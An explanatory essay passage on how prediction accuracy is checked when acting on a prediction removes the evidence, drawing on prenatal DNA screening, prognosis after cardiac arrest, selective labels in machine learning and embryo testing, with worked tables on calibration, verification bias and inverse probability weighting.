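The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised in 2015 against deciding to end a pregnancy on the basis of cell-free DNA screening alone. This is professional advice, and patients can decline the test. A clinic could make it a strict rule by refusing to schedule a termination until the confirmatory result arrives. That would prevent the most harmful use of a false positive, but the rule would also apply to a woman whose scan shows severe malformations, or who has decided to end the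 pregnancy for other reasons. Where the law sets an early limit on termination, a patient could pass it while waiting for the result.

A milder rule would make confirmatory testing the default. The clinic would book the test as soon as a positive screening result arrived, and a doctor would discuss the chance of a false positive with any woman who wanted to go ahead without the test. Some women would still decline, as about one in ten did in Guangxi even with counselling and insurance. Where insurance doesn't cover the test, the default would burden poorer patients more.

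The second stage also has weaknesses. Chorionic villus sampling can repeat some of the screen's errors because both tests rely on the placenta. Confirming only positive results misses the three affected pregnancies that SMART's screen classed as low risk. Patients also have to believe the second result, and the woman at Stanford did not.

The equivalent for AI systems in general is to check an answer against an independent source before acting. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) proposes making such checks a normal part of using AI, prompted by phrases such as "I'm not sure". Its experiment with 196 people and field study with 145 found benefits for users' experience, which does not show that they caught more errors. Asking the same model to explain its answer is a weak check because the explanation can repeat the mistake.

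### Is better calibration enough?

Srinivasan and Thomason showed doctors confidence scores that were perfectly calibrated by design. The doctors' decisions still depended heavily on their trust in the AI, so calibration alone did not ensure that they used the scores well.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that matching people's trust to a system's reliability works only for well-defined questions. In their example, an AI correctly tells a hiker which of two paths is shorter, but the shorter path has no shelter and a storm is coming. They object that researchers now apply the same approach to much less defined problems, as in a 2026 study by Victor Ojewale and colleagues of visual uncertainty cues in personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions. In prenatal screening, calibration helps to answer the well-defined question of whether a fetus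 has trisomy 18, but no probability can settle what a woman should do about the answer.

Calibrated scores can be hard to use even for a well-defined question, because the user also has an opinion. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) addressed this problem. The table shows how many of 200 hypothetical patients, each assessed by both a doctor and an AI, have the disease.

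| | AI gives 40% | AI gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks disease unlikely | 5 of 50 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Doctor thinks disease likely | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 60%. Although the AI is perfectly calibrated, a doctor who thinks the disease is likely should then treat when the AI gives 40% and withhold treatment when it gives 60%. Hardly anyone would discover this rule, because people expect a higher score to mean a higher risk.

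*Human-aligned calibration* rules out such reversals. It requires that the true chance of disease not fall when either the doctor's or the AI's confidence rises and the other's stays the same. The AI doesn't have to be as confident as the doctor. One way to meet this requirement is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's scores separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, the system would show 10%, 70%, 70% and 50% in the four cells, and the doctor could treat whenever the number was above 60%. The system therefore has to record the doctor's judgment before showing its own, and it needs enough past cases at each level of the doctor's confidence.

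*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested whether an AI's probabilities can teach people to judge their own uncertainty. Three hundred novices estimated the chance that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each. For the next 100, they saw the prediction of an AI that was 94% accurate. In the final test, they judged new images without feedback or AI.

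Every participant saw predictions from the same AI in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were underconfident given its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the underconfident display improved people's own calibration. That group's calibration error, the reliability part of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups stayed at about 0.065. Nearly half of all participants' first estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they were right only about 70% of the time. The underconfident display showed people a level of confidence that suited their own ability. Those who saw it became more cautious in general but showed no sign of learning which cells were hard to judge. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all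 three groups.

The experiment measured learning without the AI in a single session, not decisions made with it. The opposite display may be best for those decisions. The paper cites a 2022 study by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues in which making an AI appear more certain led people to trust it more and decide more accurately.

Neither finding justifies secretly changing a patient's probability. A distortion that helps overconfident people could make underconfident people worse, and it can move the stated risk across someone's decision threshold. Making a display more cautious moves every probability towards 50%, which raises the stated risk of a rare condition. For example, replacing the odds with their square root turns a risk of 1 in 1,500 into 2.5% and a risk of 1% into 9%. A woman with a 1% risk whose threshold for amniocentesis is 4.5% would have an invasive test that her true risk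 doesn't justify.

People who discovered the distortion would also have reason to doubt every later number. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* itself rejects covert misreporting. It recommends keeping the accurate probability available, disclosing any change made for teaching, and explaining its purpose.

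## How can predictions be checked when the decision removes the evidence?

Researchers can calculate a positive predictive value (PPV) only from positive results that someone later checked. If a woman ends a pregnancy because of a positive screening result and nobody examines the fetal cells, her result drops out of the calculation. The same happens with any prediction if acting on it prevents the outcome from appearing. Published PPV and calibration figures then describe only the checked cases, which may differ from the rest.

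### Verification bias and selective labels

*Verification bias* arises when the same factor affects both how likely a result is to be checked and whether it is correct. Suppose 200 women have a positive screening result, and those with an abnormal ultrasound are more likely to have a confirmatory test.

| | Positive results | Correct | Checked | Correct among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
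| Abnormal scan | 100 | 80 | 90 | 72 |
| Normal scan | 100 | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| All | 200 | 100 (50%) | 120 | 78 (65%) |

The true PPV is 50%, but the clinic's records show 65%. Within each row, the checked results are as likely to be correct as the unchecked ones. The overall figure is too high because women with abnormal scans make up half of the positives but three quarters of those checked. A report that gave every woman a 65% chance would look perfectly calibrated in these records.

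The bias can run the other way, as it probably did in Ganzhou, where many of the likeliest positives never had a chromosome test.

Machine learning researchers call a related problem *selective labels*. A label is the known outcome a model learns from, and labels are selective when human decisions determine which cases have one. A bank finds out whether applicants repay a loan only if it lends to them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives examples from child welfare agencies and from courts, which find out whether defendants reoffend on bail only if a judge releases them.

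*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), while its users want P(Y | X). Here Y is the outcome, X is the recorded information, and D = 1 means that the human decision allowed the outcome to be observed. A loan model, for example, estimates how likely applicants with given records are to repay if a loan officer has approved them. Refused applicants with the same records may have a different chance of repaying, because the officer also knew things that the records leave out.

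### What prenatal studies can check

Dar and colleagues limited verification bias in SMART, their study of 22q11.2 screening, by requesting a DNA sample at the end of every pregnancy, regardless of the screening result or any earlier amniocentesis. After a pregnancy loss or termination, they could use tissue from the pregnancy. They also compared the DNA in each pair of samples to catch mix-ups, and excluded 49 pairs that didn't match.

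About 2,600 of the 20,887 women still had no genetic outcome, mostly because the researchers lost contact with them or never obtained a sample. Three of these women had a high-risk result. If all three results were correct, the PPV would be 12 of 41 (29%), and if all three were false, it would be 9 of 41 (22%), both close to the published 24%. The 75% sensitivity is less certain because it is based on only 12 affected pregnancies, and at the study's base rate, one or two of the 2,600 were probably affected too.

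A study limited to women who chose invasive testing would have made the screen look less accurate than it was. Of the 38 women with a high-risk result, 21 had invasive prenatal testing, which confirmed the deletion in three, a PPV of 14%. Among the other 17, six results were correct (35%). This difference could be due to chance, but earlier ultrasound findings are also a likely reason. In four affected pregnancies, ultrasound had shown a heart defect before the blood test, which made the deletion more likely, and none of these women had an invasive test.

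Retrospective studies of women who chose amniocentesis can err in either direction, depending on who declined it and why. They also provide little evidence about missed cases, because few women with a low-risk result have the procedure.

### Self-fulfilling predictions after cardiac arrest

Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If the doctors believe that a patient will never wake, the family usually chooses to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death makes the prediction look correct even if the patient would have recovered, a problem known as a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. Doctors who learn from such deaths may become more confident in unreliable warning signs. A termination after an unconfirmed prenatal result, by contrast, leaves unknown whether the result was correct.

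*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 patients from one American hospital. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome despite continued treatment. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest when doctors might have limited treatment. The share of all patients who had the potential for a good outcome is therefore between 26%, if none of these 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have.

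To narrow this range, the researchers asked 38 experts to review the uncertain cases, with at least three experts per case. The experts estimated each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. In 36% of cases, they all put it below 1%, a threshold doctors often use in these decisions. In 16%, they all put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 48%, they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

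These estimates are opinions, and nobody can compare them with what would have happened with continued treatment. The researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and the experts gave all of them a chance above 25%. That shows the experts could recognize patients who recovered, but not that they were right about those who died. The experts' own experience also came from hospitals where withdrawing treatment keeps doctors from discovering mistaken predictions.

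Researchers can also check predictions by following patients whose doctors continued treatment. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. Within two weeks, 16 patients had at least two unfavourable signs, such as absent eye reflexes and severely abnormal electrical activity in the brain. All 16 had a poor outcome a year later.

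With only 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that PPV goes down to 79%, far from the certainty needed for a 1% threshold. But the researchers cite larger cohorts from South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal had little or no influence on the results. Those cohorts also had no false positives for pairs of recommended signs.

One of the German patients had two unfavourable signs in the first week. Both were gone by the second week, and the patient later had a good outcome. If doctors had withdrawn life support in the first week, the patient's death would have counted as evidence that the poor prognosis was correct.

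This design doesn't remove the bias completely. The doctors knew the test results and may have treated some patients less intensively because of them. The study also left out patients from whom doctors withdrew life support early. The researchers compared 39 of these patients with the rest and found that their test results were at least as bad as those of patients with known poor outcomes. Probably few of them would have recovered, but the comparison can't prove it.

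### AI models trained on these patients

Developers building an AI model to predict recovery must decide how to handle patients whose outcome nobody can know. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) tried ten methods on the records of 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had died after withdrawal. The table shows five of the methods. Researchers can calculate the AUROC, the measure of discrimination, only for patients with known outcomes.

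| Treatment of unknown outcomes | AUROC, known outcomes | Withdrawn patients with a predicted chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave these patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use every expert's estimate | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

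The models look equally good on the patients whose outcomes are known. But if a hospital withdrew life support whenever the predicted chance was 1% or less, it would do so for about half of the other patients using one model and almost none using another. For 323 patients, at least one of the ten models predicted 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. Recalibration can't show which model is right, because there are no outcomes to calibrate against.

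Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, propose evaluating the two groups of patients separately. They use real outcomes for patients who have them and the experts' average estimate for the others. Three of their models differ mainly in how much training pulled their predictions towards the experts' estimates:

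| Influence of the experts | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes (lower is better) | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The model trained only on known outcomes is probably too optimistic about patients whose outcomes are unknown, since doctors tend to continue treatment when a patient seems likely to recover. Adjusting the predictions towards the experts' judgments made them much less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Of those patients, 68% recovered, so giving each of them a 68% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.218, better than either model that used the experts. Agreement with the experts also doesn't guarantee accuracy, but reporting it alongside accuracy for known outcomes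 lets a hospital see the trade-off, which the AUROC doesn't show.

Monitoring a model after a hospital adopts it can be misleading too. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. They describe a hospital that uses predicted survival to choose which cancer patients get radiotherapy. The following numbers are invented:

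| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive after six months with radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Alive after six months without it | 60 | 20 |

At first everyone gets radiotherapy, and a model correctly predicts survival of 60% for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing tumours. The hospital then stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumours, to spare them the side effects when their prospects are poor. As a result, 20 more of them die, while the patients who still get radiotherapy gain nothing from it. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because survival in the two groups is now further apart.

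A calibration check would reveal the change because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But if the developers updated the prediction to 20%, the model would be calibrated again and the hospital would still be withholding a useful treatment. van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, if all patients previously received the same care, a model that is calibrated both before and after adoption has changed no outcomes. Lost calibration can therefore mean that a model is either helping or harming patients, and the hospital has to compare survival before and after adoption to find out which.

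### Embryo testing

Some people who have in vitro fertilization pay for *PGT-A*, a test that looks for missing or extra chromosomes in a few cells from each embryo. Clinics usually choose embryos labelled normal for transfer to the womb and may discard those labelled abnormal. If patients never use embryos labelled abnormal, a clinic's birth records will contain no false positives, even if many of those labels were wrong.

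This gap in the evidence also affects patients who sue. In June 2026, the US District Court for the District of Colorado dismissed *Tyman v. CCRM Parent Holdings, Inc* (2026), a proposed class action in which patients alleged that a fertility company had made misleading claims about PGT-A, including that it was 95% to 98% accurate. The judge held that the patients had no standing to sue because none alleged that their own test was inaccurate, or that they had miscarried or failed to become pregnant. The judge did not decide whether the company's claims were true, and the dismissal, which was without prejudice, does not bar a new complaint.

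According to Mealey's *Women Ask Judge To Reconsider Order Dismissing Suit Alleging Faulty Embryo Tests* (2026), the patients argued that the ruling set a burden "scientifically and practically impossible to satisfy" because of how the technology works. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a patient can know that she miscarried after the transfer of an embryo labelled normal. But someone who discarded a healthy embryo because of a wrong label cannot discover the error, and that may be the most serious harm the test can cause. A laboratory can retest an embryo that is still frozen, but the newly sampled cells may differ from the first ones because an embryo can contain both normal and abnormal cells.

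Other federal judges have reached different conclusions. A Delaware judge dismissed a similar case in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Ovation Fertility Defeats Deceptive Genetic Test Marketing Suit*, 2025). An Illinois court allowed warranty and fraud claims against another company to proceed (Bloomberg Tax, *Fertility Patient Advances Bulk of Genetic Testing False-Ad Suit*, 2026). In further lawsuits, patients say they discarded embryos after two New Jersey companies misled them (The Independent, *Patients misled by genetic-testing companies and discarded healthy IVF embryos, lawsuits claim*, 2026).

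The direct way to check a PGT-A label is to transfer embryos without knowing it, as doctors did in a 2021 study by Ashley Tiegs and colleagues. None of the 102 embryos that the test labelled abnormal led to a lasting pregnancy. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to about 4%, so this laboratory's abnormal label predicted failure very well. The result doesn't show that all 102 embryos had abnormal chromosomes, because many transfers of normal embryos also fail.

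That result doesn't cover every embryo a clinic might reject. In 2015, Ermanno Greco and colleagues reported transferring 18 *mosaic* embryos, whose samples contained both normal and abnormal cells, to women who had no embryos labelled normal. Six healthy babies were born. A clinic that discarded all such embryos would never have learned that some could develop normally.

### Remedies and their limits

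The most reliable remedy is to check a random sample of results, which avoids bias in which ones get checked. This works well for positive results if people agree to take part, but refusals can bring the bias back. It works badly for rare misses. SMART's screen missed 3 affected pregnancies among 17,976 low-risk results, so a random sample of 1,000 of those results would probably contain none. After cardiac arrest, random checking would mean continuing life support against some families' wishes.

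Testing tissue after a termination can show whether a prenatal result was right. This comes too late for that patient, but it would help later patients by revealing false positives that people had acted on. Testing requires consent and a usable sample, and placental tissue can repeat the screen's error. When a patient dies after withdrawal of life support, an autopsy can show brain damage, but no test can show for certain whether the patient would have woken.

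In a *blinded study*, researchers keep the prediction from the people making decisions until the outcome is known, so the prediction can't cause the outcome. This is easiest for a new test that nobody relies on yet. The German researchers could not withhold their results, because the tests were part of normal care. A blinded trial may also hide the treatment instead of the prediction. In a trial of fever treatment after cardiac arrest, whose protocol is *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the doctor who makes the prognosis doesn't know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. This makes the comparison between treatments fairer, but the patient's own doctors can still act on the prognosis.

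A registry can record every positive result and what happened next, including cases with no known outcome. Researchers could then calculate the PPV twice, first counting every positive result with a missing outcome as correct, then counting them all as false. The range is narrow if few outcomes are missing, as in SMART (22% to 29%), and nearly useless if most are missing, as after cardiac arrest (26% to 86%). If laboratories report only confirmed cases, researchers can't calculate this range.

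Statistical corrections try to produce a single figure from incomplete data. *Inverse probability weighting* counts each checked case more heavily if cases like it are rarely checked. In the example of 200 women, the clinic checked 90% of positives with an abnormal scan and 30% of those with a normal one:

72 / 0.9 + 6 / 0.3 = 80 + 20 = 100 correct results out of 200

This recovers the true PPV of 50%, but it needs two assumptions:

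- *Missing at random*: among women with the same scan result, those who had the confirmatory test must be as likely to have an affected fetus as those who did not. Suppose doctors had urged testing when the blood test's signal was strong, and the records didn't include the signal. If only 4 of the 70 unchecked results with a normal scan were correct, the true PPV would be 45%, but the correction would still give 50%.
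- *Overlap*: every kind of case must have some chance of being checked. If no woman with a normal scan had the confirmatory test, the clinic would have no results to weight.

Schoeffer and colleagues found that neither assumption held for their cardiac arrest patients. Some had such clear signs of brain damage that doctors almost always withdrew life support, and the decisions also depended on conversations with families, which the data did not include. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the same two assumptions to obtain exact results. If decision-makers saw information missing from the data, the paper offers only a range.

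Differences between decision-makers can sometimes supply the missing evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) considers cases that are assigned roughly at random to strict and lenient decision-makers. A lenient loan officer approves some applicants whom a strict one would have refused, and their repayment records show how often such applicants repay. But this method can't show whether applicants whom every officer refuses would have repaid.

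### Why the prenatal case is unusually favourable

Prenatal screening has two advantages that many AI predictions lack. Researchers know roughly how common the main chromosomal conditions are, and amniocentesis can show with near certainty whether a fetus has one. A laboratory can therefore calculate the expected PPV from the base rate, sensitivity and specificity, then compare it with confirmed results. A woman can also check her own result before acting on it.

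A laboratory that doesn't know the base rate could still measure the PPV directly by running confirmatory tests on a random sample of positive results, but it couldn't predict the PPV for a different group of patients.

Losing the near-definitive test is worse, because even sensitivity and specificity then become uncertain. When a condition is rare, a small error rate in the reference test can greatly distort the screen's measured sensitivity. Suppose SMART's researchers had used a reference test that wrongly found the deletion in 0.1% of unaffected babies. It would have labelled about 18 of the 18,002 unaffected babies as affected, more than the 12 who actually had the deletion. The screen would then have appeared to catch about 9 of 30 cases, a sensitivity of 30% instead of 75%.

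The patient also loses the option of waiting for a reliable answer. After cardiac arrest, the nearest substitute is to continue treatment and see whether the patient wakes, which can take weeks and may leave a survivor with severe brain damage. When a detector flags an essay as AI-written, the teacher rarely knows what share of the class used AI, and if the student denies using it, there may be no later test to settle who wrote the essay.
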